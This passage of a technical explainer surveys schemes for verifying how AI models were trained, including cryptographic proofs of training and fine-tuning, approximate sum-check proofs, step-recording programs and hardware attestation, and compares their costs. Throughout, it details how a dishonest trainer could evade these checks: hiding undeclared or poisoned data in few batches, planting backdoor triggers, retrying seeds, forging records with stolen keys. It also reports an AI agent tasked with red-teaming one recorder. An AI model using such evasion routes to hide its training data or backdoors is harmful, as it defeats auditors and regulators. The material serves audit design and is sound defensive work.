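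Garg and colleagues combined succinct proofs with a technique called MPC-in-the-head. The prover imagines 512 parties who carry out the training together, each holding only a share of the data, and commits to a record of what each party did. The verifier then examines the records of 64 parties chosen at random. The shares contain enough redundancy that a cheating prover must falsify at least half of the records to change the result, so the chance that the verifier sees no falsified record is at most 1 in 2⁶⁴. An honest prover's data stays private because the shares of 64 parties reveal nothing about it.

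The technique handles rounding efficiently, but the prover still took about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training, which took one second. The prover spent nearly 90% of that time checking that the shares matched the committed data, and could reuse that work when training another model on the same data. The total excludes a preparatory phase that Garg and colleagues did not implement.

Neither of the first two systems saved the verifier any computing. Garg and colleagues' verifier needed 27 seconds to check one second of training. In zkDL, a training step takes about four billion arithmetic operations, which an A100 can do in a few milliseconds, but checking the proof took 190 milliseconds. A verifier allowed to see the data could have rerun the training faster. The proofs did offer privacy and certainty about every step.

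Kaizen and SUMMER proofs take a fraction of a second to verify however long the training run is, so for long enough runs, verification is faster than rerunning the training. Generating the proofs takes much longer. With batches of 16, one pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 steps, and proving them at 22 minutes each would take 48 days. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that its method, which replays training using logged rounding decisions, was about 220 times faster than Kaizen on the same task. But its log grew by 1.2 MB at every step, while Kaizen's whole proof was 1.36 MB.

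### What a valid proof leaves open

A zkPoT proves the computation claim for every step of the declared run, so decoys are useless. Interpolated checkpoints and forged batches also fail, because the proof allows no tolerance. It also establishes part of the data claim that spot checks could not. Once the starting weights are fixed, even one undeclared example in a million steps would make the statement false. The prover can also link the proof to the model in use by proving that an answer came from the committed weights.

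The proof does not show that the data were accurate, legal or free of planted examples. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity, which means that a program ran as claimed, from data integrity, which means that its inputs came from the claimed source. Even data from the right source can be wrong, and a zero-knowledge proof makes this harder to notice because the verifier never sees the examples. To establish facts about the committed dataset, the prover would need further proofs, such as one that it contains certain records or that a trusted supplier signed every record. A proof that the dataset does not contain a set of exam questions would not rule out a paraphrase of them.

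The starting weights can also carry the influence of undeclared data. If the prover can choose them freely, it can train on a forbidden dataset first and prove only the later training. Garg and colleagues make the starting weights public, and a verifier could require the prover to generate them from a public seed. The prover could still train a second model on the forbidden data and use it to write or label examples in the declared dataset. The proof would still be valid because it covers only one run.

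Proving that the run was genuine does not settle who owns the model either. Fang and colleagues could not rule out that a thief could find a valid training run that leads to the stolen weights and takes little compute. The thief could then prove that run as easily as the owner could prove the original.

The prover may also have tried many random seeds and proved only the run it liked best. Suppose one seed in 100 produces a model that passes a fairness test. A prover that tries 300 seeds has a 95% chance of finding at least one such model, and needs to prove only that run. At the speeds in Garg and colleagues' experiment, 300 training runs would take five minutes, compared with 70 minutes for a single proof.

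Garg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could choose the randomness. It would have to do this after the prover had committed to the data, or the prover could select data to suit the seed. The prover could still abandon a disappointing run, change one record, and request a new seed because the dataset was technically new. To prevent this, the verifier would have to record every request and limit how many each prover could make.

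## How far have cryptographic proofs got with language models?

The largest network in the first proofs of training had about 12 million weights. Researchers have since reported proofs for language models a thousand times larger. These proofs cover either fine-tuning steps that change a small part of the model or how well a finished model performs. Researchers have not reported a proof of training such a model from scratch.

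### Training only an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. The developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

In a typical model with 13 billion weights, W might have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain about 82,000 numbers. The developer trains only B and A, which make up the adapter.

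*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, now called VeriLoRA, that proves fine-tuning steps for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. It adds an adapter to one matrix in each attention layer. Because the original weights are frozen, the prover can commit to them once and reuse the commitment at every step, and it doesn't have to prove any updates to them.

The prover must still account for the whole model, because every example passes forward through all the layers and the gradient passes back through them. Freezing a layer's weights removes only one of its three large matrix products per step, the one that computes the gradient for those weights. Training less than 1% of the weights therefore saves only about a third of the large multiplications.

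On one A100 GPU, proving one training step took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the slowest, OPT-13B. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, bringing the total for OPT-13B to about 13 minutes. Verification took less than four seconds. Each step used a single training example and plain gradient descent, whereas developers normally fine-tune with larger batches and an optimizer such as AdamW.

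*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme that proves AdamW updates and ties the proof to records about the data. The prover commits to a manifest that lists the data sources, their licences, the preprocessing and a quota for each epoch. The proof shows that the batches came from the committed data and met the quotas, and the prover can hide which examples it used. The proof would not detect a false licence label in the manifest.

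Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step on texts of 2,048 tokens. They merge the proofs into one certificate of 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. These times can't be compared directly with VeriLoRA's. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey of proof costs by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), lists the model size as not reported and the hardware as two to four GPUs.

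### What would a million steps take?

At 250 seconds per step, one GPU would need about eight years to prove a million steps. With OPT-13B's commitments, it would need about 25 years.

Proving can be spread over many GPUs, even though training steps have to run in order. After training, the prover knows the weights before and after every step, so it can prove all the steps at the same time. The verifier then checks that each step starts from the weights committed at the end of the previous one. A thousand GPUs could finish in about three days, or nine including the commitments. The total computation is still about 69,000 GPU-hours, not counting the commitments.

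The adapter also makes parallel proving easier because the prover has to save only the weights that change. With the dimensions above and 40 layers, an adapter takes about 13 MB at four bytes per number. A million copies would take 13 TB, compared with about 52,000 TB for the full model. The proofs are larger than the adapter, since VeriLoRA produces 136 to 233 MB of commitments per step. A long run would need a way to merge the proofs, as Akgül and colleagues do.

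Each VeriLoRA step covers only one training example. With batches of 64, one GPU would need more than four hours to prove each step if the work grew in proportion to batch size.

Even these figures may be too low. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, timed it again. For a model with 7 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens, they report that proving took 253 seconds, 11,100 times as long as the ordinary step, which implies that the ordinary step took 23 milliseconds. But an A100 at full speed would need about 180 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes of the whole model. The ordinary step they timed therefore seems to have covered only part of the model, perhaps one of its 32 layers.

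The proof may also have covered only one layer. Xia and colleagues tested zkLLM too, which uses similar methods to prove a language model's answers. It took 48 seconds to prove the forward pass of one layer at the same text length, so proving both passes through all 32 layers in 253 seconds would be surprisingly fast. If VeriLoRA's 253 seconds were for one layer, a full step would take more than two hours, and a million steps would take one GPU over 250 years.

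### Where does the proving time go?

VeriLoRA's prover works with numbers of about 255 bits, so it can't directly use the fast 16-bit circuits that GPUs use for training. It also has to account for every intermediate value in the training step. For a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, which is possible on one GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time.

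Longer texts produce more intermediate values. The table gives the times Xia and colleagues measured for one VeriLoRA step, excluding the one-time commitment to the frozen weights.

| Length of text | Proving, 7 billion weights | Verifying | Proving, 13 billion weights | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 s | 12 s | 45 s | 13 s |
| 512 tokens | 76 s | 18 s | 95 s | 20 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 40 s | 327 s | 47 s |

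Verification took much longer here than the four seconds Liao and colleagues reported. As with zkDL, a verifier with access to the model and data could rerun the step faster.

For the 7-billion-weight model, opening commitments took 47% of the proving time at 64 tokens and 26% at 2,048. Opening the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while opening the intermediate values took nine times as long for the longest text as for the shortest. Lookups for functions such as softmax took between 27% and 39% of the proving time.

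Because proving time is spread over several operations, speeding up one of them has a limited effect on the total. If opening commitments took no time, the proof at 2,048 tokens would be only 1.35 times faster. Chimera, one of the GPU systems in the survey, runs the sum-check eight times faster but speeds up the whole proof by at most 1.64 times. Xia and colleagues also made four software changes to zkLLM. Some helped and others hurt, and together they reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

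Special hardware may eventually bring larger gains, but designers have mostly built it for other kinds of proof. Of the 20 accelerators in the survey, nine mainly speed up two operations, elliptic-curve sums and a finite-field version of the Fourier transform. The systems for large language models spend much of their time on lookups and sum-checks, and none of the 20 was built around lookups. Only three were evaluated on neural networks, and those networks were all image classifiers. Memory is also a limit, since the longest proof for the 13-billion-weight model did not fit on a 40 GB GPU.

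Provers can also save time by removing unnecessary equations. Software that translates a neural network into equations often checks the range of the same number several times. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed these duplicate checks from proofs about the outputs of trained models and reduced proving time by a third on average.

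Removing too many checks would let a dishonest prover forge proofs. Suppose a proof requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y both lie between 0 and 10. Either range check can be removed, because it follows from the other one and the equation. If both were removed, a prover could claim that x is 1,000 and y is −990.

### Can a proof cover floating-point training?

Proofs of training for language models, like most earlier ones, cover fixed-point arithmetic, so the weights in the proof differ slightly from those that a GPU produces in floating point. A developer could release the fixed-point model, but its quality would be somewhat lower. Akgül and colleagues report that their method raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. If the developer released the floating-point model instead, the verifier would have to accept a small difference between its weights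 and those in the proof, much like the tolerance that forgers exploited in proof-of-learning.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, instead describes a way to prove that a result is approximately correct. In each round of the sum-check, the verifier accepts if the two sides of the equation differ by no more than a small amount δ. The proof shows that the claimed sum is probably within Δ of the true one. Both the prover and the verifier can use floating point.

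Δ has to be far larger than δ, because a cheating prover can shrink its error from round to round. Suppose the claimed sum is too high by 1. If the prover sends g + 0.5 in place of the true polynomial g, the values at 0 and 1 also add up to 1 too much, so the check passes. The error is then only 0.5 at whatever random point the verifier picks. Halving each round, it falls to about a billionth after 30 rounds, enough for a sum of about a billion terms. This doesn't work in a finite field, because the final check there is exact and any remaining error fails it.

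If the polynomial has v variables and degree d in each, Bitan and colleagues show that a claim with an error above Δ passes with a probability of at most

vd/|S| + 2^v · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where |S| is the number of points the verifier can choose from and c is about 2d when the protocol uses complex numbers. The first term is the same as in the exact protocol, and the second accounts for shrinking errors.

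They also calculate that, when checking a sum of about a billion products, Δ must be about 2¹¹¹ times δ to catch a false claim half the time, and about 2²²⁷ times δ to miss fewer than one in a billion. The most precise floating-point format that GPUs handle directly has only 53 significant binary digits, so the prover would have to represent each number with several machine words to reach this precision.

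*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from a single sum to calculations made up of layers of additions and multiplications. It sets the permitted errors backwards from the input so that a large error in the output can't disappear on the way. The precision needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Both papers are theoretical, and neither presents a system for proving training. In *Spain*, DeStefano, Golub and colleagues (2026) built a general proof system for numerical calculations in which the equations only have to hold approximately. They report that it improves on natural baselines by several orders of magnitude.

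Approximate proofs would still be hard to apply to a whole training run. They bound how far a result is from what exact arithmetic would give, but small rounding differences can grow enormously during training, as they did in the ResNet-20 reruns. An honest floating-point run might therefore end too far from the exact result to meet any useful bound. Proving each step separately would keep the errors small, but a dishonest trainer could then exploit the permitted error at every step.

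### Proving the result instead of the training

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid the problem of long runs by not proving the training at all. Their protocol proves how well a finished model predicts text that the auditor chooses:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and an acceptable range.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor then chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
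4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves the result, without revealing the weights.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the result is in the acceptable range.

Because the trainer commits first, it can't adjust the model to suit the test texts. The auditor can also ask for other results, such as the improvement over an earlier committed model or the difference in loss between two groups.

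Liang and colleagues estimate that proving would take 41 to 59 seconds for one text of 512 tokens on four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds on a 13-billion-weight model. Verification would take less than half a second. Committing to the weights would take another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the trainer needs to do this only once per model. They added up these times from separate tests of the main operations, using synthetic numbers, and did not time complete proofs.

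Proving takes the same time however long the model trained, because the proof contains no gradients, optimizer or training data. It certifies an outcome, not the gradient steps, although the title describes it as a proof of training. A thief who commits to a stolen model would pass as easily as its owner, and so would a developer who trained on forbidden data. A customer can use the proof to check whether a model meets a promised standard, but it establishes none of the four claims about how the model was made.

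### When a valid proof is misleading

A valid proof can still mislead people about a model's quality if the test doesn't represent how they will use the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked schemes that certify a model on a fixed audit dataset. They designed training data that produced a model with a certified accuracy of over 99% on the audit data but an actual accuracy of less than 30% on new samples from the same distribution. The attack exploited the assumption that a model that does well on the audit data will do equally well on similar data, and it didn't break the cryptography.

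Liang and colleagues propose choosing the test after the trainer has committed to the model, so that the trainer can't target known test data. This works only if the trainer can't predict the test. If the auditor picks questions from a public benchmark, the trainer can train on the entire benchmark beforehand.

If a model fails on 1% of inputs, the auditor also needs about 300 random texts for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Proving those 300 results one at a time would take about 11 hours for the 13-billion-weight model. Random texts would almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

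Proofs of fine-tuning assume that the prover committed to the advertised base model. VeriLoRA can keep that model's weights secret, so the verifier needs other evidence of this. Knowing the model's size and design isn't enough because, as Xia and colleagues point out, a provider can choose a large model's weights so that it does no more than a much smaller one, and a proof of its output will still be valid.

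The equations also have to describe the intended calculation. Xia and colleagues used a modified version of zkLLM for their software tests. Its code did not tie the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. VeriLoRA may have a different problem, because the gradient formula Liao and colleagues give for a layer omits the residual connection, which adds the layer's input directly to its output. If the code follows that formula, a valid proof certifies an update that differs from true gradient descent.

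## Can the trainer's own machines produce evidence that others can trust?

A verifier can check a cryptographic proof without trusting the trainer's machine, but producing the proof takes thousands of times as much computation as the training it covers. The trainer can produce evidence with far less computation if the verifier trusts one component of the machine. That component can be a program that records the training as it happens, or a chip that signs a statement about the software it ran.

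### Recording every step

Witnesses, a system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, relies on a recording program that runs alongside the training program and writes an entry for every step. During training, the recorder also repeats about 1% of the steps on the trainer's own GPUs. The verifier later needs only the record, the starting weights and the final weights, and can check them on a single processor core.

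For each step, the recorder does the following:

1. It fingerprints the weights and the optimizer state, and hashes the batch.
2. After the step, it fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these values together with the previous entry and uses the result to draw a random number, which decides whether to replay the step.
4. If the draw selects the step, it runs the declared training program again from the old weights and optimizer state, and compares the results.
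5. It signs the entry and adds it to the chain.

The draw of which steps to replay comes after the fingerprints and depends on a secret inside the recorder. A trainer therefore can't predict the draw, or try several false versions of a step until one avoids replay. Each entry must start from the fingerprints that ended the previous one, which makes it harder to swap the model between steps. The recorder also uses each signing key only once and derives the next key from it with a hash, so someone who steals the current key can't rewrite earlier entries.

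Replaying on the same GPUs avoids rounding differences between chips, but the system may introduce a small rounding error of its own. To save memory, the recorder discards the old weights and recovers them later by subtracting the update from the new weights. In floating point, this does not always return exactly the original numbers. Liu and Sharma's proof that honest runs always pass does not account for this error.

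Replay would also prove little if the training program could read hidden data. The recorder therefore replays the compiled version that JAX or PyTorch exports, which receives only the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. The recorder also measures the program's size, so that a trainer can't build a whole dataset into it. A strict size limit would exclude a copy of a stolen model too, which would block the method Chang and colleagues used to secretly pull the weights towards stolen ones. But the limit would still allow a few lines of code that plant a backdoor by inserting a trigger phrase into some examples. Verifiers don't have to see the program, but those worried about backdoors would need to inspect it.

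### Searching the record for a text

The recorder makes two kinds of hash from each batch. An ordinary hash covers the whole batch and is an input to the random draw. A rolling hash covers every run of L consecutive tokens, so anyone with a copy of a text can search the record for it.

The rolling hash treats the tokens as the digits of a number. With L = 3 and base 10, the tokens 4, 7, 2 become 472. If the next token is 5, the program drops the 4, shifts the rest and adds the 5:

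(472 − 400) × 10 + 5 = 725.

The real version uses a larger base and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Sliding the window by one token takes only a few operations, however long the window is.

A match shows that the trainer declared the text. If there is no match and every step is genuine, the model did not train on that text during the run. The system can therefore show that a set of exam questions was absent from the training data, which memorization tests like those of Choi and colleagues can't do. However, the search finds only exact copies.

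To hash the optimizer state quickly on a GPU, the recorder multiplies the state's numbers by random values that it keeps secret and then discards. Liu and Sharma prove that two different states have at most a 50% chance of giving the same result in one round. After 20 rounds, the chance of a false match is at most about one in a million.

### Fingerprinting the weights at every update

The recorder uses a random projection to avoid hashing every weight at every step, which would slow down training. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which reduces the row to a few numbers, and hashes those numbers.

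A row of four weights shows how it works. Suppose the projection reduces the row to two numbers:

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ and −3w₁ − w₂ + w₃ + 3w₄.

If the trainer changes one weight, the first number changes. If the trainer raises one weight and lowers another by the same amount, the first number stays the same but the second changes. To keep both the same, the trainer has to change at least three weights, for example by adding 1 to w₁, subtracting 2 from w₂ and adding 1 to w₃.

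The same holds for longer rows. If a random matrix projects a row down to l numbers, any change that leaves all of them the same almost surely alters at least l + 1 weights in that row, because the effects of l or fewer changes can't cancel out.

The second check takes advantage of this by comparing one randomly chosen weight exactly whenever the recorder replays a step. If a hidden change alters 90% of the model's weights, the check finds it 90% of the time.

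A change can escape the projection and still be very small, however. Suppose each row has 1,000 weights and the projection reduces it to 10 numbers. A trainer could hide a change in just 11 weights of a single row. In a model with two billion weights, a random pick would land on one of those 11 about once in 180 million replays. Liu and Sharma's general bound allows for this case. If a run contains k false updates, the chance that it passes is at most about

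(1 − p(l + 1)/N)^k

where p is the share of steps that the recorder replays and N is the number of weights. With p = 1% and a million false updates, the bound guarantees only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of detection.

Changes to the data are much easier to catch, because the recorder compares the whole optimizer state when it replays a step. A false batch gives a different gradient, which changes the running averages AdamW keeps. The weak bound matters when a trainer edits the weights directly and leaves the optimizer state as honest training would have it. Changing eleven weights in one step may not matter much, but such edits could add up over a long run, and the projection would not reveal their sum either.

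### What did the tests find?

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model, split across two H100 GPUs, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer state to ordinary memory and writing the record, and little went into replaying 1% of the steps. In a short comparison on a 100-million-weight model, the training loss was identical to the last bit with and without the recorder.

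They also added, removed and swapped training sequences without declaring the changes. By replaying 1% of the steps, the system detected nearly every attack that earlier research suggests is large enough to poison a model. The detection rates closely matched the theory. Choi and colleagues' memorization test did worse, particularly on added data.

In these tests, the false data was spread evenly over the run, which helps the verifier. If a false step fails whenever the recorder replays it, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 95% for 300 false steps but only 1% for a single one. A trainer who wants to slip in 300 undeclared examples can therefore lower the risk by putting them in fewer batches:

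| Undeclared examples per false step | False steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 10 | 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 300 | 1 | 1% |

Concentrating the examples may make them less effective, since models partly forget examples from much earlier in training. But the trainer can limit this forgetting by choosing a step near the end of the run.

To stop a trainer from repeating a run until the random draws miss every false step, the verifier issues a new random number for each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Without this rule, a trainer with 300 false steps would need about 20 complete runs to pass once. The rule hardly affects a trainer with one false step, which would probably pass on its first run.

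In another test, Liu and Sharma attacked the fingerprint directly. They took an honestly trained model with 100 million weights and used AdamW to change its answers on chosen texts while trying to keep its projection and its answers on the training data the same. They also removed the part of each update that would change the projection. Every altered model they plotted still differed detectably from the original, and reducing the difference made the attack less effective.

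This is encouraging, but any projection onto fewer numbers misses some changes to the weights, and a better attack might find useful ones. The tested changes were also made after training, so the final checkpoint's full hash would expose them if the trainer had entered that checkpoint in the record. Edits to the weights during an unreplayed step have no such protection, because the recorder fully hashes only the checkpoints that the trainer chooses to release.

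### Can the trainer tamper with the recorder?

The recorder runs on the trainer's machine and replays the steps itself, so the verifier has to trust its reports. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes that the recorder's work comes with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The fast version, which they used for the speed measurements, instead relies on obfuscation, which hides the recorder's code and keys in a scrambled program. They assume that the trainer can't alter the program, imitate it or extract its code.

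If that assumption fails, the other protections fail too. A trainer with the signing keys could forge an entire record without training anything. A trainer who could only read the recorder's secrets could predict which steps the recorder would replay and cheat on the other 99%.

The recorder also shares a Python session with the trainer's code, which could try to modify the functions the recorder calls. The system checks those functions for changes every time it uses them, but Liu and Sharma call this protection best-effort.

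The system has not had a full professional security audit. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid record that hid undeclared training data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours, but a determined trainer could spend months studying a copy without anyone seeing the failed attempts.

This matters more when a cheat has more to gain. Liu and Sharma also released a public leaderboard for researchers' recorded training runs, but a leaderboard position may not be worth the trouble of breaking the obfuscation. A developer hiding a forbidden dataset from a regulator would have much more reason to try.

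### What does a signed measurement prove?

Secure hardware can replace the obfuscated program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operating system can't read or change. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes software when it starts inside the TEE and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

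A signed measurement shows which software a genuine chip loaded, but not whether that software works correctly or what data it later processed. Attestation can serve as a proof of training only if the software hashes its inputs and outputs and the hardware also signs those hashes.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The signed statement contains hashes of the dataset, the training settings, the model's design and the trained weights, and a report on the GPU. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements of the software and the GPU with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA. Because the statement covers every step that the software ran, one false step is no easier to hide than many.

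A large training dataset has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change it after the software has hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each example when training reads it. Because training reads the examples in random order, the software multiplies their hashes modulo a large prime, which gives the same product in any order. Each hash includes the example's position in the dataset, so swapping two examples in the dataset still changes the product.

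Training GPT-2 in the same secure environment took 425 minutes with this method and 401 minutes without it. When the dataset fit in protected memory, a single hash was enough, and it took about two seconds.

### The FLI and Mithril demonstration

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated a simpler form of attestation called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). As the machine starts, the TPM stores hashes of the firmware, the boot software and important system files in its registers.

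According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert then adds hashes of the base model and other inputs, runs the training, and adds hashes of the results. The TPM signs these values together, which ties the finished weights to the declared code and data. Users have to compare the input hashes with known values themselves.

AICert was a proof of concept that covered only fine-tuning on publicly available data and ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* lists GPU support as "coming soon", although Aguirre and Millet give the use of GPUs as a reason for building the system. As of August 2025, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still advised against using AICert in production.

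Aguirre and Millet also write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. But AICert doesn't inspect the code or data for backdoors, according to its documentation.

AICert also depends on the cloud provider. As Millet explains in *AICert v1.0*, it uses a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the physical component, and the provider vouches for the TPM's signing key. Unlike a TEE, a TPM doesn't isolate a running program. Aguirre and Millet planned to add Azure's confidential GPUs next.

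### Confidential GPUs

NVIDIA has since extended its secure hardware from single GPUs to groups of them. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists multi-GPU modes for the H100, H200 and B200. On the H100 and H200, the mode covers eight GPUs and the switches between them, but NVIDIA dropped encryption on the connecting links to improve performance. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected group, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting it.

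In an early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated that training steps on four GPUs would take 8.68 times as long on average in trusted execution environments. Training slows because GPUs exchange gradients in many small messages, and each one must be encrypted and checked. Grouping the gradients into larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL from 41.6 times to about three times.

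Newer hardware does much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) timed training steps on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with and without the confidential mode.

| Model | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
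| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The extra time came entirely from encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and the calculations ran at full speed. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which matches Asad and Grunseid's results for running finished models but not for training them.

Connecting several machines is harder. GPUs normally exchange data directly with the network card, but the confidential mode blocks this, so the data must take a slower encrypted path through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on training. They expect a new standard for connecting devices securely to make the direct exchange possible again, but the hardware they tested doesn't support the standard yet.

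### Checking ordinary GPUs from a secure processor

A trainer without confidential GPUs can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a secure area of a CPU, to check part of their work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a design in which the provider fine-tunes a model on ordinary hardware and commits to its intermediate states. The client then chooses parts of the run, and the TEE on the provider's CPU recomputes them and reports only whether the results match the committed states. The model stays secret, and the client doesn't have to trust an obfuscated program.

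*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the secure CPU a larger role in training that adds random noise to protect people's privacy. The CPU generates the noise and updates the weights. An ordinary GPU calculates the gradients, and the CPU recomputes a random sample of that work to check it. Neither design needs special GPUs, but both can miss a few false steps, as Witnesses can.

Attestation can also help in federated learning, where the organizer can't see the participants' data. In *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024), each participant's hardware signs evidence of the data that went into its calculation and the update that came out. A free-rider who invents an update would have no valid evidence for it.

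### Trusting the chip maker

With secure hardware, the verifier has to trust the companies that make the chips. PAL\*M, for example, depends on Intel and NVIDIA to build the hardware correctly and to supply the reference values for its measurements. Someone who extracted a signing key could produce validly signed statements about training that never happened. In a treaty between rival states, one side might reject signatures that depend on a company in the other's territory.

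A developer who trains in its own data centre has physical access to the chips, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security analysis. A verifier could rely less on the signature by asking for a few intermediate checkpoints and replaying the training steps between them on its own hardware. A cheat with a stolen signing key would then also need checkpoints that pass the replay.

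## Is any scheme practical for a large pretraining run?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Nobody has published a proof of a pretraining run with hundreds of billions of weights. Open-1B, the largest run so far that outsiders can replay exactly, has 1.6 billion weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets out a plan for much larger runs, but most of its figures are estimates.

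The table compares this plan with the main families of schemes. Figures are measurements unless marked otherwise, and model sizes are numbers of weights.

| Scheme | Extra work for trainer | Work for verifier | Storage | Largest model tested | What the verifier must trust | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a tolerance | Saving checkpoints | 0.3% to 100% of training (calculated) | 84 GB down to 0.2 GB for ResNet-20 (calculated) | 23 million | Honest errors stay within the tolerance | Tiny updates, decoys, forged batches |
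| Random checks with penalties | Hashing each stage | 6.1% of training for each of five verifiers | One checkpoint per stage | Small image classifiers | Most verifiers are honest | Collusion, profitable backdoors |
| Exact replay (Open-1B) | 5.2 times the training time | 15 minutes per step on one H100 | One checkpoint per 100 steps | 1.6 billion | Gensyn's software | False steps that nobody replays |
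| Refereed disputes (Verde) | 67% to 374% more time, plus a second run | One operation | 3.2 TB for 100 checkpoints (calculated) | 8 billion, fine-tuning | One worker is honest | Colluding workers |
| Proof of every step (VeriLoRA) | At least 1,000 times the step's own time | 4 to 47 seconds per step | 136 to 233 MB per step | 13 billion, adapter only | The cryptography and the equations | Missing or wrong equations |
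| Recording program (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time | One processor core | A short entry per step | 2 billion | An obfuscated program | A few false steps |
| Attested hardware | 11% to 24% more time | Checking a signature | A few hashes | GPT-2; 43 billion for speed only | The chip makers | Stolen keys, physical tampering |
| Sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 2% to 10% more cost (estimate) | Checking a 200 kB proof (estimate) | 81 TB for 100 steps (calculated) | None; 7 billion for determinism | A network device and the cryptography | A few false values or steps |

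These figures come from different models and machines, so only large differences are meaningful. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* compared exact replay with Garg and colleagues' cryptographic proof of training on the same logistic regression task. Replay took 7 seconds and 106 kB of storage, while the proof took 70 minutes and up to 350 MB. But the proof kept the data private and needed no trusted auditor.

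The schemes with less overhead either rely on a component that the trainer might break or miss small frauds, and proving every step is far too slow. In a June 2026 survey, Allen and colleagues still listed as an open question which "optimistic" method could check training with little overhead. In these methods, a result stands unless someone challenges it.

### Replaying a run with 405 billion weights

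Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B shows what replay would require at a larger scale. Meta trained this dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, on 16,384 H100 GPUs with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is nearly four times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Regulators rely on developers to report the operation count.

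Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a budget of $100 million and a run of 100,000 steps. The first two rows below are their figures. The others follow from their assumptions, with the full training state taking 12 bytes per weight, four for a high-precision copy of the weight and four for each of AdamW's two running averages.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Weights at one step | 810 GB |
| Weights at 100 steps | 81 TB |
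| Weights at all 100,000 steps | 81,000 TB |
| Full training state at one step | 4.9 TB |
| Full training state at every 100th step | 4,900 TB |
| Replaying one step | 264 GPU-hours, or about $500 to $1,000 |

The replay estimate assumes that each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the original cluster would need about 58 seconds per step. Each step would cost about $530 at $2 per GPU-hour, while dividing the whole budget by the number of steps gives $1,000 per step.

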